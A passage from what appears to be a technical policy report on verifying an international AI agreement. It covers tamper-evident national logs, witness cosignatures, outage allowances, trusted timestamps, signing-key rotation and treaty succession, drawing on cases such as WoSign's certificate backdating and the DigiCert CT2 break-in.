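These channels only have to be hard to block, not secret or trustworthy. If someone alters a head on the way, or a clerk mishears a letter on the telephone, the signature will no longer match, and the recipient can ask for the head again. Two channels that depend on the same power station or the same exchange are little better than one, because a single failure can block both.

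Since A has to send the heads from its own territory, it can use any of these channels whenever it wants. Its rivals' equipment and inspectors inside A may not be able to use them as freely. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations gives embassies some protection by requiring the host state to permit their official communications and leave their couriers alone. But an embassy needs the host's consent to install a radio transmitter, so B should obtain A's consent in the agreement, before there is a dispute.

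### A link that both sides can check

B's devices in A's data centers present a harder problem. A has to make sure that they send out only what the agreement permits, and B has to make sure that A does not tamper with it. The working paper on cable taps described earlier proposes an outbound link for this purpose:

1. B's device sends its hashes as pulses of light through an optical fiber.
2. A's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back into new light. This removes any message hidden in the brightness or wavelength. It can also send the pulses in batches or at random times, to remove messages hidden in the timing.
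3. A passive splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics, copies the new light and returns the copy to B's device.
4. B's device compares the copy with what it originally sent.

If A's equipment changes or drops a hash, B's device detects it immediately. But A could let the hashes pass the splitter and cut the fiber a meter beyond it. B would then receive nothing, and the device would not detect the break.

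B should therefore acknowledge each message by signing a short reply that gives the last number it received and sending it back through a separate one-way fiber. If B's device gets no valid reply within a day, something has failed between the device and B, but the missing reply doesn't show whether A is responsible. The device should store its hashes and resend them when the link returns. B will then receive the full sequence late, unless A has seized or damaged the device, which inspectors could see.

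### A witness in a cut-off country

A government can cut off internet access for many people at once. In central Moscow, mobile internet was restricted for more than two weeks, and people in some areas could reach only approved websites, according to The Insider's *Internet in central Moscow restored after weeks of shutdowns*. Suppose A does something similar to B's inspectors, who have a witness device with them in A's capital.

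The device can keep checking, saving and signing a new head every day, as long as A's log can reach it. If the blackout lasts 20 days and an inspector then brings the 20 saved heads home, B can check them against A's current log. Without the device, A could have rewritten the entries from all 20 days.

A might also stop sending heads to the device, but it could not blame the international cables, because the device is in the same country as the log, and perhaps in the same building.

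The device cannot warn anyone during the blackout or detect which heads A is showing the rest of the world. However, it could be set to stop signing after three days without a reply from B. The reply would have to acknowledge the device's last message, so that the device would also stop signing if A let messages in but blocked those going out. If inspectors in A accepted only heads signed by the device, A could not get new heads accepted once the signing stopped. The device should still save the heads it does not sign.

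B's witness at home and B's device in A must have different keys, and their signatures should never both count toward a quorum. The two machines keep separate records and A controls the connection between them, so A could show each a different version of its log and get both versions signed in B's name, even if both machines worked correctly.

### A rule with an allowance

Investigating the cause of every outage would be slow, and the cause would often remain uncertain. An agreement could instead give each log a fixed allowance and attach consequences to exceeding it, whatever the reason. The numbers might be:

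- A signs one numbered head a day at noon, and every event appears under a head within 48 hours.
- A head is on time if two of the four witnesses have cosigned it by noon the next day. A may deliver it by any channel.
- A may miss four heads in any 365 days, and no more than two in a row.
- After an outage, A's next head must extend the last one the witnesses signed, and A must send the mirrors all the entries in between.

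Readers would still want three cosignatures before accepting a head, as in the quorum rule. If at most one witness is dishonest, two cosignatures are enough to show that the head arrived on time, because at least one of those two witnesses must be telling the truth.

Four missed heads a year is close to Chrome's one percent. Whether an honest state could keep within it depends on its backups. Suppose that A's main link works on 99.5 percent of days, the CTBTO's old design target, and that a backup works on 95 percent:

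```
main link alone        0.005 × 365          =  1.8 missed heads a year
with the backup        0.005 × 0.05 × 365   =  0.09 missed heads a year
```

With the main link alone, A would exceed four misses in about one year out of 26. With the backup it would almost never do so. Both figures assume that failures are independent, and a storm can bring down two links for a week, so even an honest state will occasionally exceed its allowance. The consequences should therefore provide other parties with more information without implying that A has cheated:

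| What happens | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Up to four missed heads in 365 days | A explains each one within two days |
| Each further missed head | The other parties may inspect one site of their choice within a week |
| A third missed head in a row | Inspectors may enter the data centers the log covers and stay until heads resume |
| Ten missed heads in 365 days, or an entry that A promised and never added | A has breached its record-keeping duties |

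The allowance has to cover any 365-day period rather than a calendar year. With a calendar year, only the limit on consecutive misses would stop A from missing four heads at the end of December and four more at the start of January. A state with 20 logs could also miss 80 heads a year without exceeding the allowance for any one log, so it should have an overall limit as well, perhaps ten.

A could still miss heads on purpose. If Monday's head is the last to arrive and A skips Tuesday's and Wednesday's, it has until noon on Friday to get Thursday's head cosigned. Until then, it can edit the four days of activity logged since noon on Monday. That might help A if a leak made a recent entry embarrassing, but it would not help A conceal a month-long training run that it had already logged when the run began.

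The allowance should also apply to B's devices in A's data centers. As the working paper points out, a device can leak information by failing on purpose, so the two sides need to agree on how many faults they will tolerate. If a device may fall silent on up to four days a year, the pattern of silent days can convey about 29 bits, fewer than the 128 or 256 bits in a typical encryption key.

Under such a rule, Dubna and Kirov would have reached their third missed day by 13 August 2019 at the latest, while the simulated plume was still crossing Russia. Inspectors could have asked to enter both stations without first showing that anyone had switched them off, and Ryabkov could not have replied that sending the data was voluntary.

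## Proving when a record was made

Inspectors may need to know when a training run took place as well as whether it is in the log. Suppose an agreement bans runs above a certain size from 1 January and exempts models finished earlier. In February, country A completes a forbidden run and backdates it in its log to 20 December. The entry may describe the chips, the data and the model accurately, with only the date being false.

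A's signature on the entry doesn't prove when the entry was made, because A chose the date it signed. NIST, the US standards agency, warned in 2009 that a signing time written into a message gives no assurance unless there is some other reason to trust it. It suggested two remedies that work together. A trusted third party can sign the time, and the person who will check the message can supply data for the signer to include.

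### A limit on each side

*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) describes separate methods for proving the latest and earliest times at which a document could have been made. To show that the document existed by a certain moment, its author has to cause an event that other people observe, such as publishing its hash. The author can show that it did not exist before a certain moment by including something that nobody could have predicted until then.

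A treaty log already does the first, because every entry must exist before witnesses can cosign a head that covers it. For the second, A can copy a value from a random beacon, a service that publishes a fresh random number at regular intervals. An honest entry on 30 December might go like this:

```
09:20   the beacon publishes a new value
09:21   A completes the entry, with the value inside it
12:00   A signs the day's head, which covers the entry
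12:01   first witness cosigns
12:02   second witness cosigns
12:04   third witness cosigns
```

A completed the entry between 09:20 and 12:02. The upper limit is the second witness's time because one witness might dishonestly write too early a time.

Now suppose A writes the entry on 10 February and dates it 30 December. It can copy the old beacon value, which anyone can look up, but it cannot insert the entry under December's heads, because the witnesses have already signed those. The first head to cover the entry will be one from February.

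The agreement should therefore ignore the date A writes and use the time of the cosignatures. It also has to allow for delay. With a 48-hour publication deadline, an entry for a model finished late on 31 December might not appear until 2 January. Accepting such entries lets A backdate by up to two days, which matters little for a run that takes a month.

The beacon value guards against the opposite trick, dating a record forward. If A has to test a model for dangerous abilities every month, it might write the whole year's reports in January and enter one each month. But it could not write March's report in January if the report had to contain a beacon value from March.

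### Beacons and rivals' heads

NIST runs a prototype beacon that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. NIST numbers, dates and signs each value and includes a hash of the previous one, so even NIST could not change an old value unnoticed. The format is still provisional. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) was published as a draft for public comment, and NIST was still working on it in January 2025.

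The chain of hashes doesn't prevent someone inside NIST from learning a value before it is published and passing it to an American laboratory. China would have little reason to accept NIST's beacon as proof of when an American record was made, and the United States would have little reason to accept a Chinese beacon for Chinese records.

The latest head of the log kept by a rival, B, is a better choice. A cannot predict B's next head, since it depends on entries that A has not seen. If B logs nothing that day, the root stays the same, so A should also copy B's signature, which A cannot produce without B's key. If C suspects that B gives A its heads early, A can hash B's head together with C's, and the result will be unpredictable as long as at least one of the two heads is.

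If B also enters A's heads in its own log, the two logs date each other:

1. B signs its Monday head, and A enters it in A's log.
2. A signs its Tuesday head, which covers that entry, and B enters it in B's log.
3. B signs its Wednesday head, which covers A's.

Country A must have signed its Tuesday head after country B signed its Monday head and before B signed its Wednesday head, whatever either country's clocks showed. An entry's place in the list does not show when A wrote it, so to date a single entry in the same way, A has to copy B's head into that entry.

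A witness keeps only the latest head, so A has to keep the old cosignatures. B's log, by contrast, preserves all of A's heads. If A and B later agreed to alter A's past records, B would have to change its own log too, and any country that had recorded B's heads would detect the change.

### When the activity took place

These methods date the record, but the activity it describes may have happened at another time. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) pointed out that if any time can pass between creating a document and stamping it, no method can rule out that the document is older than its stamp. The exception is when stamping is part of the activity itself, as in their example of a telephone switch that cannot start a call without data from the record of the previous one. Taps that hash an AI cluster's traffic as it passes come close to meeting this condition.

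A could also log a run before carrying it out, for example by entering a large run as finished in December and then starting it in February. The cosignatures would correctly show that the entry dates from December. To prevent this, the agreement could exempt only models whose finished weights A had hashed and logged before the ban. A cannot compute that hash until it has trained the model, and if it invents one, it will have no matching file to show inspectors.

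### From the notebook to the newspaper

Haber and Stornetta, who worked at the American telephone research company Bellcore, took the laboratory notebook as their model. Unlike a digital file, a notebook has numbered, sewn-in pages, and a notary may stamp it regularly, so an inventor would struggle to backdate an entry.

"How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document" (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) first describes a "digital safety-deposit box", a company that keeps a dated copy of every document. The company could read the documents, lose them, or help a customer lie about a date. If customers send only a hash, the company can't read the documents, and if it returns a signed, dated certificate, it doesn't need to store anything, but it can still sign a false date.

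The main solution is to link the certificates. Each certificate includes data from the one before it, and the customer also learns who received the next one. The company cannot date a certificate forward, because it would need data from requests it has not yet received. It cannot backdate a certificate, because it has already issued the ones that would have to follow it. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next customer for theirs, then the customer after that. The company can cheat only by inventing a chain of customers longer than the doubter is willing to check.

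Their other solution has no central company. The document's hash determines which members of a large group must sign and date it, so a cheat cannot choose friendly signers. This would fail in a treaty with few members. If the hash picked three of ten witnesses, and three of the ten were A's allies, A could keep making trivial changes to its record until the hash picked all three allies, which would take about 120 attempts on average.

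In 1992, Bayer and colleagues replaced the chain with trees of hashes and proposed printing each day's final hash in newspapers, which libraries keep on microfilm. By August 1994, the Bellcore team was printing a weekly hash in the Sunday *New York Times* and planned to close its trees more than once a minute, according to a message posted by May (1994). The company Surety adopted the idea in 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020) shows Haber with the printed hash in 2018. According to Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof*, customers can check their records against archived copies of the newspaper without the company's help. The newspaper alone dates a record to within a week, but a forger would have to alter copies in libraries around the world to change the printed hash.

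Treaty records may also outlast the hash function that protects them. If someone learns to make two documents with the same hash, every date that relies on that function becomes doubtful. The remedy is to stamp the records again with a stronger function before that happens. The new stamp has to cover the document as well as its old certificate, as Bayer and colleagues pointed out in correcting Haber and Stornetta's initial view that stamping the certificate was enough. If the stamp covered only the certificate, a forger could later attach a different document with the same old hash. A would therefore need to keep its original records to renew their dates.

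### Timestamping authorities

Most commercial timestamping is simpler than linking. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, a customer sends a hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it. Software companies use these timestamps to show that they signed a program before their certificate expired.

The standard doesn't require the authority to link its stamps to each other or publish them. An authority that wants to help a customer can set its clock back and sign, and the stamp will not show that it was backdated. The scheme therefore depends on trusting the company that issues the stamps, which Haber and Stornetta had tried to avoid. A rival state would have little reason to accept stamps from an authority under A's control, though stamps from several authorities in different countries would be harder to fake.

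### Catching a clock that lies

An honest witness can still record the wrong time if its clock is wrong. B's device in A's capital is especially vulnerable because A controls the device's internet connection. If A could set the device's clock back from February to December, A could use the device to backdate its own records.

Ladd and Dansarie (2026), in *Roughtime*, describe a way to check clocks against several time servers and prove that one of them is wrong. The device sends the first server a random number. The server signs a reply that depends on that number and gives the time with a margin of error, so it cannot have prepared the reply in advance. The device then hashes the whole reply with a new random number and sends the result to a second server, and so on. Each reply therefore proves that it came after the one before. Suppose three servers answer in this order:

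```
X    12:00:00, give or take 3 seconds
Y    11:50:01, give or take 3 seconds
Z    12:00:02, give or take 3 seconds
```

Y answered after X, but the latest time Y allows, 11:50:04, is before the earliest time X allows, 11:59:57. At least one of them must be wrong, and the device can send the signed replies to anyone as proof. Z's answer suggests that Y is wrong, although X and Z might be working together to discredit it. The device goes through the servers twice because, after a single pass, no later reply would contradict the last server if its clock were fast.

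Ladd and Dansarie require at least three servers under separate control but leave open who judges the evidence. They mention an online forum with a "court of human observers" as a simple option. A treaty's witnesses could run servers for each other and let the treaty's board judge the evidence. If every server gave the same wrong time, the method would not detect the error.

The body that approves internet standards accepted Roughtime as an experimental standard on 17 March 2026. Ira (2026) forwarded the news in *Document Action* and wrote that Roughtime aims for accuracy within about ten seconds and that cloud companies already use it widely. Accuracy within ten seconds is more than enough for a log with one head a day.

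Navigation satellites are another source of time. They carry atomic clocks, and a receiver needs no internet connection to pick up their signals. The United States, Russia, China and the European Union each run a global system, so B can use one it trusts. But the signals are weak, and A could jam them or broadcast fakes near B's antenna. Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their data, which makes faking harder, but A could still record genuine signals and replay them late. The receiver's clock would then fall behind, which would let A backdate new records.

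B's device should also have its own clock. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by only a second or two a day, so it would reveal a sudden jump of several hours in the time the device receives from outside. Satellite time is evidence only to those who trust the receiver, whereas other countries can check Roughtime's signed replies.

### WoSign's busy Sunday

A Chinese certificate company, WoSign, tried to get around a cut-off date much like the one in the example. From 1 January 2016, industry rules banned new website certificates that used SHA-1, an aging hash function. Browsers enforced the ban by checking each certificate's start date, which the issuing company chose.

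In late June 2016, security researchers requested a test certificate through an online service of StartCom, a company that WoSign had bought. The certificate they received had a start date of 20 December 2015, a Sunday. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, eventually found 62 WoSign certificates with that date, according to Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom*. WoSign's staff normally issued certificates of this type during office hours on working days, with a dip at lunchtime, but the times on these 62 were spread over the whole 24 hours.

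Six of them contained signed timestamps from Certificate Transparency logs, which were better evidence because WoSign had to obtain them before it could sign the certificates. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* describes one with a start date of 20 December and a log timestamp of 18 January, so WoSign could not have signed it before 18 January. The gap between the two dates ranged from 10 to 28 days across the six. Among the 898 WoSign certificates with such timestamps, no others had a gap of more than 51 hours.

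WoSign at first admitted fault only for those six certificates and two test certificates, blaming software bugs, and maintained that it had issued the rest in 2015. The statistical evidence about lunch breaks was easier to dispute than the signed timestamps. In October it admitted backdating 64 certificates and said it had wanted to help customers in China who had to support old Windows XP computers, CIO reported. Google (2016) concluded that WoSign had knowingly backdated certificates to get around the browsers' restrictions.

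Mozilla decided to reject WoSign and StartCom certificates dated after 21 October 2016. WoSign could have evaded this rule too by backdating certificates, so Wilson (2016), in *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom*, threatened immediate and permanent removal if anyone caught it backdating. To return, WoSign would have to include in every certificate timestamps from at least two logs it did not control, one run by Google and one by another organization.

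WoSign included timestamps in the six certificates because Chrome would not show the company name in the address bar without them. A state that planned to backdate its records would leave out such evidence if it could. An agreement should therefore require every record to include a fresh value from an outside source, and treat any record without one as undated.

### Oak 2022

Wrong dates can also be accidental. On 22 March 2022, Let's Encrypt learned that some old entries in its Oak 2022 log had timestamps days or weeks later than those of neighboring entries. Gable (2022), in *Oak 2022*, traced the error to a database move in December 2021 that temporarily lost some records. During that time, Let's Encrypt's own monitoring software resubmitted old certificates as a routine test. The log did not recognize them, so it stored them again with new timestamps, and the original entries then pointed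 to the new copies. As a result, entry 135,227,797, made on 24 November, appeared to date from 9 December.

The tree's hashes still covered the original times, so the altered entries no longer matched them. But most monitors read each entry once, when it is new, and nobody noticed for more than three months. Gable warned that a dishonest log operator could exploit this by showing the true entry to monitors and a harmless one to everyone who looked later.

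Let's Encrypt scanned about 160 million entries in under eight hours and compared the suspicious ones with Google's mirror of the log, which had the original entries. It found 370 wrong timestamps and restored them all. It also planned to reread its logs regularly and rebuild their trees. Inspectors should do the same with a treaty log, at least for a random sample of old entries.

If the entries were only hashes, a mirror could show that A's record did not match but could not supply the correct time. If the time was the only thing wrong, A could still recover it by trying every millisecond of the month in question until the hash matched. A laptop could make the necessary attempts, about 2.6 billion, within a few hours, and a match would prove that the rest of the record was genuine.

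## Signing keys over the life of a treaty

Arms-control treaties can outlast the technology their parties use to check compliance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, six years before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of a digital signature. An AI agreement that lasted as long would go through several generations of signing devices and algorithms, and might lose a party.

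Country A cannot sign its log with the same key for the whole life of the treaty. If the chance of a theft is 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 45 percent. Changing the key every year doesn't make a theft less likely, but an undetected thief can use the stolen key only until the next change. Signing devices also go out of date, and replacing them can require a new key. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists a key from 2023 that was to become the new root key of the domain name system. ICANN explains that it never came into use because a move to new devices required another new key in 2024.

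### Announcing a new key under the old one

The usual way to replace a key is to sign the new one with the old one, so that anyone who trusts the old key can accept its successor. The DNS root key is supposed to last about five years, according to APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026), but the first one served from 2010 until October 2018. ICANN had planned to replace it in 2017 but waited a year because many resolvers, the servers that look up addresses for users, did not seem to have the new key yet. Engineers used the delay to contact resolver operators and the developers who had forgotten to put the new key in their software, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. The change caused only a few disruptions, which better preparation could have prevented.

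The second change has followed this timetable, according to IANA's list of ceremonies, IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* and JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026):

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | IANA generates the new key |
| 11 January 2025 | IANA publishes it under the old key's signature |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers begin to trust it automatically |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key takes over the signing |
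| 11 January 2027 | IANA revokes the old key |
| 29 April 2027 | IANA deletes the old key, and generates the next one a day later |

Before the switch to the new key, more than 95 percent of the resolvers that report their status had adopted it. According to JPRS, ICANN announced on 15 October that the switch had gone as planned. ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems were affected.

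DNS resolvers wait 30 days before trusting a new key, and restart the count if they receive a validly signed list of keys that omits it. Someone who stole the old key and announced a false successor would have to keep the real list from reaching a victim's resolver for the whole 30 days.

A treaty has a few dozen readers instead of millions of resolvers, so three months should be enough:

1. A enters its new public key in the current log, signed with both the old and the new key.
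2. During the next 30 days, each party confirms the new key with A's embassy.
3. For two more months, A signs every head with both keys. A party whose software rejects the new key will find out while the old one still works.
4. A closes the old log with a final head, which a quorum of witnesses cosigns. That head becomes the first entry in a new log.

The last step matters because a witness has no record of a new log and will accept any history A gives it. If the new log's first entry is the old log's final head, A cannot leave out the earlier history without detection.

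A should then destroy the old key, although nobody can prove that A has not kept a copy. Readers can protect themselves by accepting a head signed with the old key only if the final head extends it.

Certificate logs change keys routinely because each half-yearly log has its own key. In *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, Valsorda (2026) describes closing one of these logs. It stopped accepting certificates on 13 January, and he published its final head. He wanted to deposit its contents with the Internet Archive, but they exceeded the archive's limit of 1,100 gigabytes, so he shared them over BitTorrent instead. He took the log offline on 19 January.

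Chrome still listed the log as usable. Ayer objected that a new monitor could no longer check what the final head covered without downloading the whole archive, and that existing monitors would raise false alarms. Valsorda put the readable part back online that evening. DeBlasio, of Chrome's team, apologized for not explaining the rules better and said Chrome was preparing to remove expired logs from its list automatically. A treaty should close a log and update the list of accepted keys on the same timetable, and keep the old log readable until each party entitled to a copy confirms it has one.

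It should also pay somebody to store the copies. Roeckx, whose private collection of heads had helped explain the Trust Asia fork, wrote in the same discussion that he was still working through some of the 2025 logs but thought he would stop because he lacked the resources.

### The break-in at DigiCert

On the evening of 2 May 2020, an attacker broke into the servers of CT2, a certificate log run by DigiCert. *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* (Rowley, 2020) announced the break-in the next day. DigiCert managed the servers with Salt, a program that controls many machines from a central one, and a flaw in Salt let outsiders send commands to the central machine without a password. That machine was reachable from the public internet because the hosting company had offered no private network when DigiCert set up the log. The attacker could have used that machine to retrieve the log's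 signing key.

Rowley doubted this had happened. The attacker had made no effort to hide, had run other programs on the machines, and did not seem to know the key was there. But DigiCert had no proof either way, so Rowley recommended assuming the attacker had the key.

According to DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020), the company had planned to stop CT2 from signing as of 1 May, the day before the break-in, but postponed this after industry feedback. Parties to a treaty will also find reasons to postpone a key change, and should have to agree on a new date first.

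DigiCert then looked for the last head it could trust. Rowley chose one from two seconds after 17:00 on 2 May, about two hours before the break-in. Any promise the log had made after that was suspect, because no head from before the break-in covered the certificate. He also wrote that DigiCert had published this head at 5:00 on 3 May, ten hours after the break-in, and nobody in the discussion asked him to explain. They did ask about the time zone. Rowley answered Mountain Standard Time, while the company's public statement gave 5 p.m. in Mountain Daylight Time, which is an hour earlier. Converted from Rowley's version to universal time, the sequence was:

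```
3 May   00:00   last head that DigiCert trusted
3 May   02:00   break-in (approximate)
4 May   00:00   log stops accepting certificates
```

DigiCert advised certificate authorities to replace every promise issued after the trusted head. Chrome set its cut-off later, at the time the log stopped accepting certificates. Corey Bonnell, a participant in the policy discussion, asked why Chrome would still count promises issued during a period of about 24 hours when a thief might have had the key.

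O'Brien replied that Chrome had not based the cut-off on when it thought the key had become unsafe. As with other retired logs, no promise from CT2, whatever its date, could now serve as the required promise from a log in good standing. The cut-off only determined which CT2 promises still counted toward the total number required. An earlier date would have broken certificates whose owners had followed the rules, without protecting anyone.

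The certificates kept working because each one with a CT2 promise also had a promise from at least one other log that Chrome still trusted. If Chrome had deleted CT2 from its software entirely, millions of them would have stopped working.

Replacing the entry for CT2 in the list of trusted logs caused another problem. According to Case Taintor of the payments company Klarna, from late on 7 May some of Google's servers gave out one version of the list and others gave out another, with different information about CT2. Google was still working on a full fix ten days later. This was an accident, but a dishonest treaty secretariat could deliberately give the parties different lists and tell B that a stolen key was still valid. The parties should therefore keep the list of accepted keys in its own log, with witnesses.

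A treaty log may have no second log to confirm its entries, in which case the parties would have to rely on old heads held abroad. After an intruder got into its servers, DigiCert had to search those same servers for the last good head, whereas B could look up A's last good head in its own files. A thief who copies A's key in May can sign a head and date it April, but cannot put that head in B's files or add the witnesses' April cosignatures.

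Those cosignatures also help if nobody knows when the key was stolen. O'Brien pointed out that CT2 had been running the vulnerable software for months. A thief who had used A's key undetected for that long could have added false entries, but honest witnesses would have refused any head that changed earlier entries. A would then have to review the entries added during that time and disown those it had not made.

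A party might be tempted to disown a genuine entry that had become embarrassing by claiming that its signing key was stolen. The agreement should keep disowned entries in the log, marked as disputed, and let inspectors visit the sites named in them. If a laboratory had also signed the entry with its own key, the party would have to explain how the thief got that key too.

A signature from the stolen key can't authenticate its replacement, because the thief could use the same key to sign a different one. A could prepare for this by publishing a hash of its next public key each time it changes keys and keeping the matching secret key offline in another building. After a theft, A would reveal the next public key and everyone would check it against the hash, which the thief cannot match with a different key.

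### When an algorithm fails

A key can also become unsafe without anyone stealing it. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US standards meant to resist quantum computers. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

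On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new standards. The agency suggested longer keys for established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. An executive order from June already required the government's most important systems to switch their signatures by 2031.

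Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, and Whitehouse stressed that the deadline was not optional.

For a treaty between rivals, the secrecy may be as troublesome as the weaknesses. The US government knows which algorithms are affected and has told the British government through classified channels. Everyone else has to work from hints, as Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. That includes China, unless it has found out by other means. Witnesses mostly sign with Ed25519 and certificate logs with an older scheme, ECDSA, and no public statement reveals whether either is affected. If the United States could someday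 forge signatures in the algorithm that a Chinese log used, it would have little reason to warn China.

The new algorithms may also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. In late November, the company published research that lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA. It saw no practical consequences for today's systems, and the NSA's guidance left the lattice standards unchanged.

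The safest course is to sign every head with several algorithms that depend on different mathematics and to accept it only if all the signatures are valid. IPng's test witnesses already publish ML-DSA keys alongside their Ed25519 keys and replace them every year, according to its *Certificate Transparency* homepage. A treaty could add SLH-DSA, another American standard from 2024. Its security depends only on hash functions, which a transparency log already relies on, so it adds little new risk. The smallest SLH-DSA signature is 7,856 bytes. Ten witnesses signing with all three algorithms would add about 100 kilobytes to each head, which is no burden for a log with one head a day.

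Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes from the episode that agility, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly, matters more than faith in any one algorithm. The domain name system shows how slow replacement can be. Its root key changed in October, but its algorithm has stayed the same since 2010. ICANN consulted the public this year on replacing the algorithm, and its *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) records 12 responses, ranging from broad support to technical objections.

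An AI agreement should therefore name its cryptographic algorithms in a technical annex that the parties can change without ratifying the whole treaty again. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, let a joint commission make technical changes to its protocol without new ratification.

### Re-signing the archive

Replacing a signature algorithm protects only the heads signed afterwards. Suppose A signed a log's final head with Ed25519 in 2029, and somebody breaks Ed25519 in 2035. Anyone with the method can then work out A's old secret key from its public key, sign a different final head for 2029, and forge the witnesses' signatures in the same way. A new government that found both heads in its archive in 2040 could not tell from the signatures which was genuine.

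The witnesses can prevent this by signing the old head again while the old signatures are still reliable:

```
2029   A and the witnesses sign the final head with Ed25519
2033   the witnesses sign the same head with ML-DSA
2035   someone breaks Ed25519
2040   a forged head appears, with valid Ed25519 signatures only
```

The forger cannot add the ML-DSA signatures. Each time an algorithm starts to look weak, the witnesses repeat the procedure with a stronger algorithm.

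Signing old logs again takes very little work, because a log's final head fixes every entry in it. A treaty with 40 logs that all close once a year would have 400 final heads after ten years. A witness could arrange them in a tree and sign only the root, and nine hashes would then show that any particular head was included. Nobody would need access to A's records. Replacing a broken hash function would take more work, because A would have to hash its original records again.

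Witnesses should re-sign the copies in their own files, not copies that somebody sends them. Otherwise, a state that had secretly broken Ed25519 in 2032 could submit a forged head in 2033 and have the witnesses certify it. A witness that has lost its files should leave the re-signing to the others.

### When a state breaks up

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START, an earlier treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, in July 1991. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, before the treaty came into force, leaving its strategic weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In May 1992, these four countries and the United States signed a protocol in Lisbon under which the four took on the Soviet Union's obligations under the treaty and had to arrange among themselves for verification to work consistently across their territories. START came into force in December 1994.

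If the Soviet Union had kept a log with a signing key in Moscow, Russia would have ended up with the key. Russia could then have signed entries about missiles in Ukraine, and for five months no agreement would have settled whether it had the right to do so.

An AI treaty could close a dissolved state's log at the last head that a quorum cosigned before the breakup. Each successor would take over the original records on its territory, get its own key, and open a new log with that head as the first entry. A single national log cannot be split without breaking its proofs, so the handover would be easier if each data center had its own log from the start. The successors could then divide the logs along their new borders.

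In a civil war, two governments may both claim the key, and other countries may disagree about which to recognize. Witnesses can keep cosigning heads that extend the last one, since they don't endorse whoever sent a head by cosigning it.

### When the treaty ends

Under New START, which came into force in 2011, the United States and Russia exchanged detailed data on their forces twice a year. The exchanges stopped when Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The last complete exchange described the arsenals as of September 2022, so the data were more than three years old when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Each government still has the declarations it received, but no international agency holds a copy that could settle a dispute about what they contained.

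An AI treaty could end just as badly, and a later agreement might need the old logs as a starting point. The parties should decide at the outset who keeps what:

| Item | Keeper after the treaty ends | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Log heads and cosignatures | Every former party, and the agency | Any one copy can expose a rewritten archive |
| The operator's signing key | Nobody | A needs no new heads once the log has closed |
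| The witnesses' signing keys | The witnesses, who replace them as before | Somebody has to re-sign the archive |
| The list of accepted keys | The agency, with copies for all parties | Old signatures are useless without it |
| The original records | The state that made them, for a fixed number of years | Its rivals will not get them in any case |

The agency may close too. When the UN Security Council ended the mandate of its weapons inspectors for Iraq in 2007, it asked the secretary-general to take charge of their archives and keep sensitive information under strict control. A closed AI agency could likewise leave its log heads to the UN, but re-signing them would require staff and money, so the parties could pay into a fund in advance.

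The treaty needs a separate clause to keep the duty to preserve original records in force after the treaty ends. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the end of a treaty releases the parties from further performance unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree otherwise. A may still ignore the clause, and B could then use its heads only to check whatever records A later chose to show.

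If A alone withdraws, it should keep logging through its notice period, which was three months under New START, and then sign a final head. If it refuses, the last head cosigned by a quorum becomes the final one. A's departure also leaves the other parties with one fewer witness. Suppose seven witnesses oversaw B's log with a quorum of five. The remaining six would still need five cosignatures to withstand two dishonest witnesses, so they could tolerate only one absence instead of two. The remaining parties should therefore have a replacement ready before the notice period ends.

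## Linking laboratory, national and international logs

If every laboratory has its own log, foreign governments have many heads to collect. Eight countries with 30 laboratories each would produce 240 heads a day. Nesting the logs reduces this to one. Each laboratory adds its daily head to a national log as an entry, and each national log's head becomes an entry in an international log. Foreign governments then need to keep only the international log's head.

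### A proof through three levels

Say the seven-entry log from the earlier examples belongs to the first of four laboratories in country A. A's national log has four entries, one head from each laboratory. The international log has two, the heads of A's and B's national logs. To prove to a foreign reader that the record d3 is in the laboratory's log, A sends six hashes:

```
c, g, l   from the laboratory's log
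m         the hash of the second laboratory's head
n         the joint hash of the third and fourth laboratories' heads
o         the hash of B's national head
```

The reader builds k from d3, c and g as before, and then continues upward:

```
laboratory root      =  H(0x01 ‖ k ‖ l)

x                    =  H(0x00 ‖ laboratory head)
y                    =  H(0x01 ‖ x ‖ m)
national root        =  H(0x01 ‖ y ‖ n)

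z                    =  H(0x00 ‖ national head)
international root   =  H(0x01 ‖ z ‖ o)
```

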